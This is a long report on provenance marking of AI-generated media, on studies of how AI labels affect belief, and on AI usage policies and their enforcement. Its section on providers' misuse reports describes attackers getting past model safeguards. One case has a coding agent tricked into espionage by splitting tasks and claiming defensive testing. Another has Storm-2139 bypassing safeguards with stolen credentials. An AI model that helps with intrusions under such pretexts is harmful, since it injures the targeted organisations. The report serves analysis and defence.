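In a study at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, Young and colleagues examined what a checker could conclude about a file if its maker had used a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They listed 60 combinations of results, such as a missing record with a readable watermark, and found that only 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file still had a valid record with a matching hash, or its watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched. A fingerprint match was never enough without one of these. The figures count possible combinations, not real files, so they don't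 show what share of pictures online would pass.

Recovering a record through a watermark therefore often gives only a weak result. The stored hash matches if a platform only removed the record, but not if it also compressed the picture, and in that case the checker cannot rule out a more serious change. Young and colleagues suggest showing the public only high-confidence results, or at least clearly separating the weaker ones, and giving investigators access to the rest. This would prevent some false certainty, but many people looking at a compressed copy would learn nothing, even when its watermark was readable.

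They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. In one, which requires no forgery, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph. The tool correctly records that AI altered the picture. A platform that reads only the watermark might then label the whole photograph as AI-generated, and someone embarrassed by the photograph could cite the label to dismiss it.

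OpenAI's checking tool could cause the same misunderstanding. According to its web page, it looks for signs that the company's tools "processed" a file, which can include making a small edit to a real photograph. A better display would show where the edit was and, if possible, the original picture. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how a record can mark the region that AI changed. Platforms would have to keep and display this information, which is more work than adding a one-word label.

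In the opposite attack, someone removes the marks from a synthetic image and signs it as a photograph, perhaps with a key stolen from a camera. The false record looks valid until checkers know about the theft and the authority revokes the certificate, after which they can reject the image.

### The Nikon case

A signing key is harder to protect in a camera than in a company's own data centre, because the camera's owner can experiment with the device for as long as they like. Young and colleagues think that ordinary offline cameras cannot give high-confidence results, and that manufacturers need to protect the key and the signing process inside secure hardware.

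Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode let him get a valid signature for a picture that another camera had taken. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. The camera itself signed a false statement about the image's origin, so he didn't have to break the cryptography or steal the key.

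Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch. It told early users that the records on their pictures were no longer proof of origin, so honest photographers lost that proof too. Suspending the service had stopped new cameras from obtaining certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing pictures as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's online service.

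The standard already included revocation, a way to withdraw trust from a faulty camera, but it also works only if the viewer's software checks for it. The available checking tools did not do so by default and kept accepting Horshack's images, though they rejected them when he turned the check on. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to change its default.

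Other manufacturers have continued with signed photographs. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that issues certificates, adds trusted time stamps and checks a picture's history. Newsrooms are a promising place for this technology because they usually know their photographers and can ask them about a doubtful picture. People who see the picture on social media usually can't do that, so they have to rely on the record, if the platform shows it.

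### How many generators mark and how many platforms label

A reader sees an automatic label on a synthetic picture only if the generator marks the picture, the mark survives, the platform reads the mark, and the platform displays a notice. If each of these four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% of synthetic pictures would get a label.

The first step was already unreliable in early 2025. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, one from a neutral prompt and one from a prompt for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They then searched the files and the companies' documentation for marks. Only 19 of the 50 systems (38%) used a machine-readable mark on at least some images. Twelve of these used metadata,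 including five with C2PA records, and eight used an invisible watermark. (One used both.)

Visible labels were rarer. Four systems (8%) always added one to the picture. Five more added labels that users could avoid, in some cases by paying, bringing the total to 18%. Some smaller companies used the ability to create unlabelled pictures as a selling point.

Eight out of ten companies that ran their own models used machine-readable marks, compared with only two of the ten systems on Hugging Face. Several of the Hugging Face systems used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which provide watermarking software, but the watermark was usually missing when someone else ran the model.

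Rijsbosch and colleagues could have missed undisclosed watermarks, and their method of saving some images may have removed metadata. They also counted systems rather than images. The largest companies usually marked their images, so the share of AI-generated images with a mark may have been well above 38%. But people who want to deceive can choose a system that doesn't mark its images.

Even when a generator marked its output, platforms often ignored or removed the mark. In October 2025, the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential and uploaded it to eight social platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", appeared in a description that they had to click to open. The test used only one video, so it does not measure how often platforms label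 content, but none of the eight handled this ordinary upload as the standard intends. Several of the platforms belonged to companies that were members of C2PA.

A larger test gave similar results. In the autumn of 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from other companies' tools, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

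Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. It reported that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since the first audit. The results also depended on the device used for the upload, so a missing label did not show that a picture was real.

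Some failures came from companies marking their content in different ways. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of the OpenAI content in the March audit. But some images from Meta's AI tool were labelled only on Meta's Instagram, and not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube. Meta had marked its images with an IPTC field for AI-generated content, stored as ordinary metadata. C2PA uses the same vocabulary inside its signed records, so platforms could probably support both without much difficulty.

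These audits tested an easy case, because the testers used well-known generators and did not try to hide anything, and the platforms had promised to label such content. Results improved within a few months, which suggests that the problem was partly a lack of effort. Public audits and the new legal duties to mark content may help with that, but they will do less about content from generators that add no marks.

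Checking a picture yourself is not yet a good substitute for a platform's label. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for only six, and fooled all but one of those.

### Records that expose people

Records of origin can also identify people who need to stay anonymous. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes a scenario from the human rights organisation WITNESS, which generally supports rules on AI transparency. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software that asks for her name, email address and country. By default, the software adds her account details to the record of every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She tries to send the clip anonymously to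 a press freedom group, but its record contains her name.

This case is invented, but it could happen without malice or malfunction. C2PA responds that its core standard does not require a record to identify anyone. A separate extension, Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, ties a named person to particular statements in a record. The standard also allows people to redact information. In C2PA's example, a human rights organisation removes the details of a person who filmed police violence, and the edited footage still has a record that a court could check.

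These protections help people who know about them. The filmmaker's software used an optional feature, but she never had a real chance to decline it. People can't redact a name they don't know is in a file, and those in the most danger may have the least time to look. A safer design would leave names out unless the user added them for a particular file. Microsoft has also released a prototype of signing methods that protect privacy better than ordinary certificates.

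Software settings cannot keep a journalist anonymous if the law requires a name. WITNESS warns that a government could require journalists to register before their work can carry a valid record, or forbid platforms from distributing work without one. Neither rule would require a change to the standard. An official might adopt such a rule in good faith, to fight disinformation, without realising what it would expose.

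Viewers face a smaller risk. If their software has to fetch a record from a website, the site's operator may learn who looked at which file and when. C2PA acknowledges that web links in files can cause software to "phone home" in this way. For a watermark lookup, the software can reduce this risk by reading the watermark itself and sending the identifying number instead of the whole picture.

Some measures that make records more durable also make these privacy risks harder to avoid. When a social network strips metadata from an upload, it removes the filmmaker's name. But if her software has stored a copy of the record in an online database and put a watermark in the clip, anyone with access to the database could use the watermark to find her name.

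## 2023 to 2026: experiments on whether labels change belief

A label on a synthetic picture prevents harm only if it changes what people believe or do. "AI-generated" describes how someone made the content, not whether it is true, since a news site can illustrate an accurate story with a synthetic image and a real photograph can have a false caption. Ideally, a label would tell people where the content came from and make them doubt false claims without making them doubt true ones. Since 2023, researchers have tested all three effects, mostly in online surveys that randomly assign people to see content with or without a label.

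### True and false headlines

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in total. In the first, nearly 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines laid out as Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. For each story, they saw either the original headline or one that ChatGPT had written. One group saw no labels. Three groups saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all the ChatGPT headlines, on half of them, or on half of the ChatGPT headlines and half of the human ones. A fifth group saw "False" on every false headline. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they were to share it.

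The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points and the "False" label by 9.33, so participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean false. But the AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it did not help participants tell them apart. Human-written headlines mislabeled as AI-generated lost about as much credibility as correctly labeled ones.

The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and UK, looked at why. The label had no significant effect on participants who read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved the style, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. When participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the label lowered ratings about as much as one with no explanation. People apparently assume full automation unless told otherwise, so a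 label that states how much AI did would be fairer to accurate content. The publisher's reason for using AI also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to a synthetic news image used to protect someone's privacy than to one used to save money, although both reduced trust in the organisation compared with a photograph.

Volunteers on online survey panels may not be typical of the public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment that instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults drawn from postal addresses. Each read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC web page. Half saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article. This label lowered perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale, and the effect was smaller among people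 who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The researchers suggest that unfamiliarity with the technology caused part of the distrust. If so, the effect may have shrunk since the survey in mid-2024.

### The wording of labels on images

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested several labels on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One post showed Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. Participants said how likely they were to share the post and then, after some unrelated tasks, whether they believed its claim.

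Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. In the second experiment, a label that said the image was AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. But "AI-generated" alone did not significantly change willingness to share the post in either experiment.

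Participants rated the origin label clearly better than "False" or "Misleading" at helping them understand how the image was made. Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that origin labels suit platforms that only want to inform, and that warnings about harm work better against misinformation. However, a platform can add an origin label automatically when it finds a mark in the file, whereas someone has to check the claim before adding a warning.

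That study could not show how labels affect belief in true claims, because every image in it was misleading. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the US and EU. The posts combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and another saw posts of which a third were mislabelled.

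When a false claim came with an AI-generated image, participants correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it did not. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply that labels raised the odds of a correct answer here by about a quarter. But the coefficients also imply that labels made people less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, lowering the odds of a correct answer by about a fifth, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, lowering the odds by about 15%. Overall, the two groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, but the difference was barely significant.

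The overall result depends on the mix of posts, and this experiment used equal numbers of each kind. The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI-generated images on fact-checking sites, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false posts. If true claims with AI-generated images are also rare in people's feeds, labels would do less damage there than in the experiment. The damage would increase as publishers use AI for ordinary illustrations.

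### Persuasion

Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that propaganda can persuade people without saying anything false. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the arguments. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the text, others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest nothing about the author.

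The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but they changed their minds about as much as people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points, and the 95% confidence interval allows for a reduction of at most 1.73 points, or about 18% of the messages' effect. The label also made no significant difference to perceived accuracy or willingness to share. However, it described the source as an "expert AI model", which is flattering, and a plainer label might have made readers more sceptical. The researchers had also chosen policies on which few people hold firm views.

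*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes experiments by Teigen and colleagues in which people did, however, judge arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. The results may differ from those of other studies partly because people are poor judges of what persuades them. Gallegos and colleagues measured support before and after reading, and they cite earlier evidence that ratings of a political message's quality do not necessarily match its effect on opinions. Similarly, readers of the labelled article in the British experiment thought it less accurate but supported basic income just as much.

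*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, another review, describes research by Ji and Zhang on AI-written corrections of health misinformation. Labeling the corrections "AI-written" made them less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for some of the loss.

### Viewers who know a video is fake

A deepfake video, which shows someone saying or doing something they never did, can influence people even after a clear warning. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The first two used a video of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe, and the third used a video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The researchers made a genuine version of each video with an actor and a deepfake with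 the same script.

Some participants first saw a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others saw only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The table gives the share who believed the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Warning | Bribe: deepfake | Bribe: genuine video | Meat: deepfake | Meat: genuine video |
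|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 90% | 88% | 83% |
| General | 63% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Specific | 47% | 66% | 56% | 79% |

The bribe figures come from the second experiment, which also had a control group whose video had background noise over the confession. In that group, 10% thought the official guilty because of the video, so the specific warning removed only about half of the deepfake's influence. Some viewers did not believe the warning, but this does not explain the whole result, because in the first experiment 54% of the warned participants who agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to find the official guilty.

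The official was fictional, however, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story whether or not the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule out that their framing of the task affected the results. The groups in the table were also small, with 34 to 60 people each.

A larger follow-up gave a similar result. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, had 1,250 people in the UK read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was probably false made them less sure of the politician's guilt, but they were still surer than people who had seen no video. This is a better test because the accusation came from a witness and the warning addressed its truth. However, the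 case was again fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky were part of the team. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on another study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks did not fully reverse the effect.

### Unlabelled fakes

If some items carry a warning, people may assume that someone has checked the rest, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on warnings about disputed content, in which the effect persisted even after researchers explained which items got a warning.

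Evidence is mixed on whether labelling AI-generated content changes belief in unlabelled content. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either of their two experiments, even though they told participants in the second that every AI-generated headline would be labelled. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI-generated images made people more likely to believe false claims accompanied by human-made images. The results may differ because an unlabelled picture, unlike a headline, looks like evidence that something happened.

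The results are less clear for AI-generated images that a platform fails to label. People in the group with labelling errors believed false claims with AI-generated images more often than people in the group with correct labels. But this could be because some images lacked a useful warning. The difference does not show that an unlabelled fake looked more genuine than it would have if no posts had labels.

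If labelling some fakes makes people more likely to believe unlabelled ones, incomplete labelling could do more harm than good. Suppose an unlabelled fake gains as much credibility as a labelled one loses, and people see every fake equally often. Labels then reduce belief in fakes overall only if platforms label more than half of them. In Indicator's 2025 audit, platforms labelled a third.

### Denying real recordings

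Someone caught on a genuine recording can also claim that it is fake. The support they keep by doing so is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, then saw a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or a deepfake.

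Williamson’s summary of the research, *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, reports that politicians’ false claims of “fake news” preserved more support than an apology or silence, including among voters of different parties. The claims were less effective when there was video of the wrongdoing. Another summary, *Cry fake news and gain support*, reports that they worked at least as well as an ordinary denial, that a fact-check could eliminate the benefit, and that they did not reduce trust in the media. Politicians have always been able to deny wrongdoing, so the extra benefit of blaming AI may be small. It may grow as convincing synthetic video becomes common and video evidence becomes easier to dismiss.

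Falsely labeling a genuine video as a deepfake gives some support to a person who denies that it is real. When Clark and Lewandowsky put such a label on the genuine bribe video, the share of participants who judged the official guilty based on the video fell from 90% to 66%. For the genuine influencer video, the drop was small, and ratings of her guilt did not differ significantly. A general warning about deepfakes also reduced belief in the official's guilt, although it did not make people significantly more likely to think the video was fake. The researchers therefore advise against general warnings.

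Content warnings also do little to help people find fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos after a warning that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% flagged the deepfake alone, and nearly half flagged more than one video.

### Behaviour in a real feed

All these experiments made people pay more attention than they usually would online. Clark and Lewandowsky excluded participants who could not answer a question about the video, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked after every post whether its claim was true. Someone scrolling through a feed may spend a few seconds on a post and never notice the label. Even in Wittenberg and colleagues' survey, where each person saw just one post, some participants said they had missed the label at first.

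Surveys also usually measure what people say they would do, which can differ from what they do. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments that compared AI and human communicators. AI did worse at changing people's intentions but no worse at changing their behaviour. A single session also cannot show whether people who see hundreds of labels come to ignore them or learn to interpret them better.

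*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes an intermediate method in which researchers build a mock social network and record what people click and share. Participants still know they are in an experiment, and their friends are not there to see what they share. Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman studied a real network, Twitter, but they examined warnings about misinformation rather than AI labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that these warnings did not change how people interacted with posts overall, although warnings that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction.

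A platform could test AI labels directly by showing them to a random half of its users and comparing what each half shares. Google used a similar design to test its text watermark on about 20 million chatbot responses. A test of that size could detect effects too small to show up in a survey of a few thousand people, and even a small effect could matter for a false claim that reaches millions.

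## 2020 to 2026: usage policies and their enforcement

A usage policy applies to the person making content, whereas labels are aimed at the audience after the content is published. The policy gives the provider grounds to cut off customers who break the rules. OpenAI has relied on such a policy, backed by monitoring, since it stopped reviewing applications in 2022.

### What the customer agrees to

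Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, explains how developers make these rules binding. A company that hosts its model usually puts them in its terms of service, or in a separate document that the terms refer to. A developer that publishes weights can put them in the licence. A customer who breaks a hosted service's rules has broken a contract, and the provider can limit the customer's requests or close the account without going to court first. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal to OpenAI itself.

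A usage policy covers more than a model's trained refusals because it applies to what the user does as well as to the content of the request. A fraudster who has an OpenAI model write a courteous bank letter for a scam breaks OpenAI's rules even though the model complied, but OpenAI can act only if it finds out what the letter was for.

Firms that build products on a model take on duties too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds authorised resellers and the end users of other companies' products that include Claude. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the version in force since 12 November 2026 requires firms that use the model for advice on matters such as law, medicine, credit, housing and employment to have a qualified person review its recommendations and to disclose that they use AI. When Anthropic revised the policy in 2025, it limited these duties to outputs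 that consumers see, so they apply to an insurer that shows Claude's advice to its policyholders but not to a software company that supplies an analysis to the insurer.

Klyman argues that such policies also move responsibility, and often legal liability, from the company to the user. Meta's Llama licences, for example, make users cover any third-party claim against Meta over their use of the model. Shifting responsibility this way makes more sense for a fraudster than for someone in crisis who asks a chatbot about self-harm and so breaks a rule meant to protect them.

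### 127 prohibitions

Klyman compared the usage policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Eighteen of the developers kept the weights of their main model closed and 12 published them. Nineteen were based in the United States. He read each policy line by line, listed the 127 distinct uses that at least one policy forbade, and recorded which policies mentioned each use.

Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, and privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Far fewer policies mentioned political content such as campaigning (nine), medical advice (eight), weapons (seven) or surveillance (seven). Misinformation appeared more often than child sexual abuse material, which Klyman suggests may be because some developers care more about political and reputational risk than about harm. Another possible explanation is that all 30 policies already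 forbade illegal content in general, which covers child abuse material but not most false statements, so developers had more need to name misinformation.

The lists also varied widely in length. Anthropic named 69 forbidden uses, OpenAI 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which develops the Falcon models, six. Developers of open models named slightly more on average than developers of closed ones (24.5 against 20), but the number varied much more than this within each group. One of Klyman's explanations is that an open developer loses little by adding a rule it cannot enforce.

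A count of this kind measures how detailed a policy is, and a short policy with a broad ban on illegal use may forbid nearly as much as a long one. The differences still make enforcement harder for cloud companies, which would have to apply a separate set of rules to every model they sell. Amazon's cloud service distributed models from Anthropic and six other developers, including Amazon itself, and Klyman found that Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60% of the 127 items. He found little evidence that any cloud company enforced a separate policy for each model.

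Developers also disclosed little about how they enforced their own rules, and the law rarely required enforcement. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies but not to act on them. China's interim rules of July 2023 do require providers to respond to illegal use with warnings, restrictions or suspension.

Researchers who test models for faults can also violate usage policies. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. OpenAI's 2026 policy still forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so an outsider who reports a way around its safeguards risks losing their account.

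### How the main policies read in 2026

OpenAI's current policy bans ordinary customers from some uses, including weapons development, fraud, malicious hacking, academic dishonesty and political campaigning. It allows others on conditions. A firm may automate decisions that materially affect someone's housing, job or credit only with human review, and a tool that gives tailored legal or medical advice must involve a licensed professional. The policy also lets OpenAI exempt a particular partner from some restrictions for a particular use, after reviewing the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply.

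Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* relies more on intent than OpenAI's policy does. It forbids impersonating someone, making misleading claims about democratic processes, or passing off generated content as purely human work, if done "in order to deceive". It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. An honest election leaflet would break OpenAI's ban on campaigning but not Google's rule on misleading claims. Google's wording is fairer to honest campaigners but harder to enforce, because Google would have to know whether the leaflet was true and what its author wanted readers to believe.

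OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to train rival models on their models' outputs. Such rules were already common in 2024, when 22 of the 30 policies Klyman studied banned either this practice or building a competing service. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the latest wording of its rule as a clarification of existing restrictions. The rule now covers using a model to write training tasks or to score another model's answers, even for someone else's project. OpenAI justifies the rule on the grounds that copying can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That is a real risk, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competition.

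### From a flag to a ban

Enforcement usually starts with automated systems and ends with human review. Google combines the two to detect misuse, and the other large providers do much the same. Human review requires more information about the user than automated detection does.

| Step | What the provider needs | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | The request and the answer | The wording may not reveal the purpose |
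| Account history | Stored requests that it can link to one customer | Short retention, or work split between accounts |
| Human review | Permission and time to read conversations | Promises of confidentiality, too many flags |
| Warning or ban | A way to recognise the customer later | A new email address or someone else's credentials |
| Referral | A real identity and evidence of a crime or danger | Doubt about how serious the threat is |

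Classifiers can check every request, but most of their alarms are false, so providers also look at an account's history. If an account sends hundreds of questions about weaknesses in named companies' networks, faster than anyone could type, that calls for an explanation even if a single question would not. Providers can also look for accounts that share a payment card or an internet address, or that are active at the same times each day. A reviewer then has to decide whether the customer is an intruder or a security firm hired to test a client's defences, and may need to ask the customer.

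Privacy promises limit these steps. Many business customers do not want their supplier to store or read confidential material. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept API requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, which is too short for a reviewer to study six months of behaviour. It could also agree to keep none of an approved customer's content. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for US national security customers, limits enforcement further. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything.

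Klyman points out that strict enforcement, by contrast, requires providers to monitor their users closely, which leaves them with a large store of private conversations that could leak. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping only the conversations its software flags, but it then loses harmless-looking requests that might have helped reveal a pattern of misuse.

The hardest enforcement decision is whether to refer a user to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that its reviewers might report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not reporting cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. In June 2025, it had banned a user in British Columbia over violent content. Staff had considered telling the police but decided that the case did not meet the threshold. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then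 told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its revised rules, and that the user had opened a second account after the ban.

With hindsight, the threshold was too high in that case. But one case isn't enough to decide where it should be, because a lower threshold would also send the police to people who were writing fiction or venting anger. To set it, OpenAI would need to know how many similar conversations it reviews each year and how few of them end in violence.

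### What the providers' reports record

Since 2024 the large providers have published reports on misuse that they found and stopped. Their cases range from clumsy propaganda to serious intrusions.

In January 2025, Google reported that government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used its chatbot Gemini. They mostly used it for ordinary work such as research, translation and fixing code, and Google concluded that Gemini made them more productive without giving them new abilities. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies, including scam networks, influence operations and hacking groups.

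In August of the same year, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts, built a classifier for this type of activity and gave technical details to the authorities.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's coding agent to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work and that people made only a few decisions per target. The operators had split the work into tasks that each looked harmless,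 and had told the model that it was helping a security company with defensive tests. The agent also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, closing accounts and notifying victims as it identified them. The requests were worded to hide their purpose, but their volume and pattern across the account history revealed it. Relying on history delays detection, however, and the group had already broken into some of its targets by the time a pattern was visible.

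These reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, but poor evidence of how common they are. If a provider reports finding 40 networks, readers can't tell whether it missed ten others or several hundred. If its next report lists 60, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or a larger team of investigators. The case studies also don't show how many innocent customers lost their accounts.

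In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to carry them out. The estimate is useful because it compares a benefit with a harm, but the harm is harder to count. People who want to check a suspicious message usually say so, whereas a scammer's request may look like ordinary correspondence.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. By publishing a report, a company can warn other defenders and show that it is vigilant, but it can also advertise its model's capabilities. After the espionage disclosure, some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not released the technical traces that would let them check it. But a company has little to gain from inventing a story in which its own product broke into organizations like its customers. The claim that the intrusions happened is more credible than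 the 80–90% figure, which outsiders cannot measure.

### Stolen keys, false accounts and second attempts

A ban works only if the provider has identified the right customer. Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139 shows how identification can fail. The network's members collected customers' credentials that had leaked onto public websites and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's hosted versions of OpenAI's models. They altered the services to bypass safeguards and sold access to other people, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. To the provider, the requests appeared to come from paying customers who had passed whatever checks applied to them.

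Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court let the company seize a website that the network depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and elsewhere. The lawsuit let Microsoft act against the network's operators, which it could not do by closing accounts because the accounts belonged to the victims. But the lawsuit took months and a large company's legal department, so few misuses will justify one.

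Some people open accounts in bulk. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic had to connect the accounts before it could see the copying, and resellers made this harder by mixing the traffic with requests from unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic closed.

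Anthropic was both a party to this dispute and its investigator, and copying harms its business whether or not it harms anyone else. But the numbers illustrate a general weakness of closing accounts, which is that the user can open another. For an organised group, this may take a few minutes and a new email address.

A user can also take a refused request elsewhere. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the user later returned with a progress report to edit.

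If providers shared information about banned users, those users would find it harder to switch providers. Wrongful bans would also become more serious, because one company's mistake could lead the others to ban the same person. Sharing doesn't help with models that run on the user's own computer. For the most capable hosted models, providers have begun to check identities before granting access, which makes it harder to open a new account.

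### A policy against a government

All these measures depend on the provider having power over the customer. In a 2026 case, the customer was the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under looser rules than those for other customers. By January 2026 the rules allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The order describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model.

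In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

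Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk.

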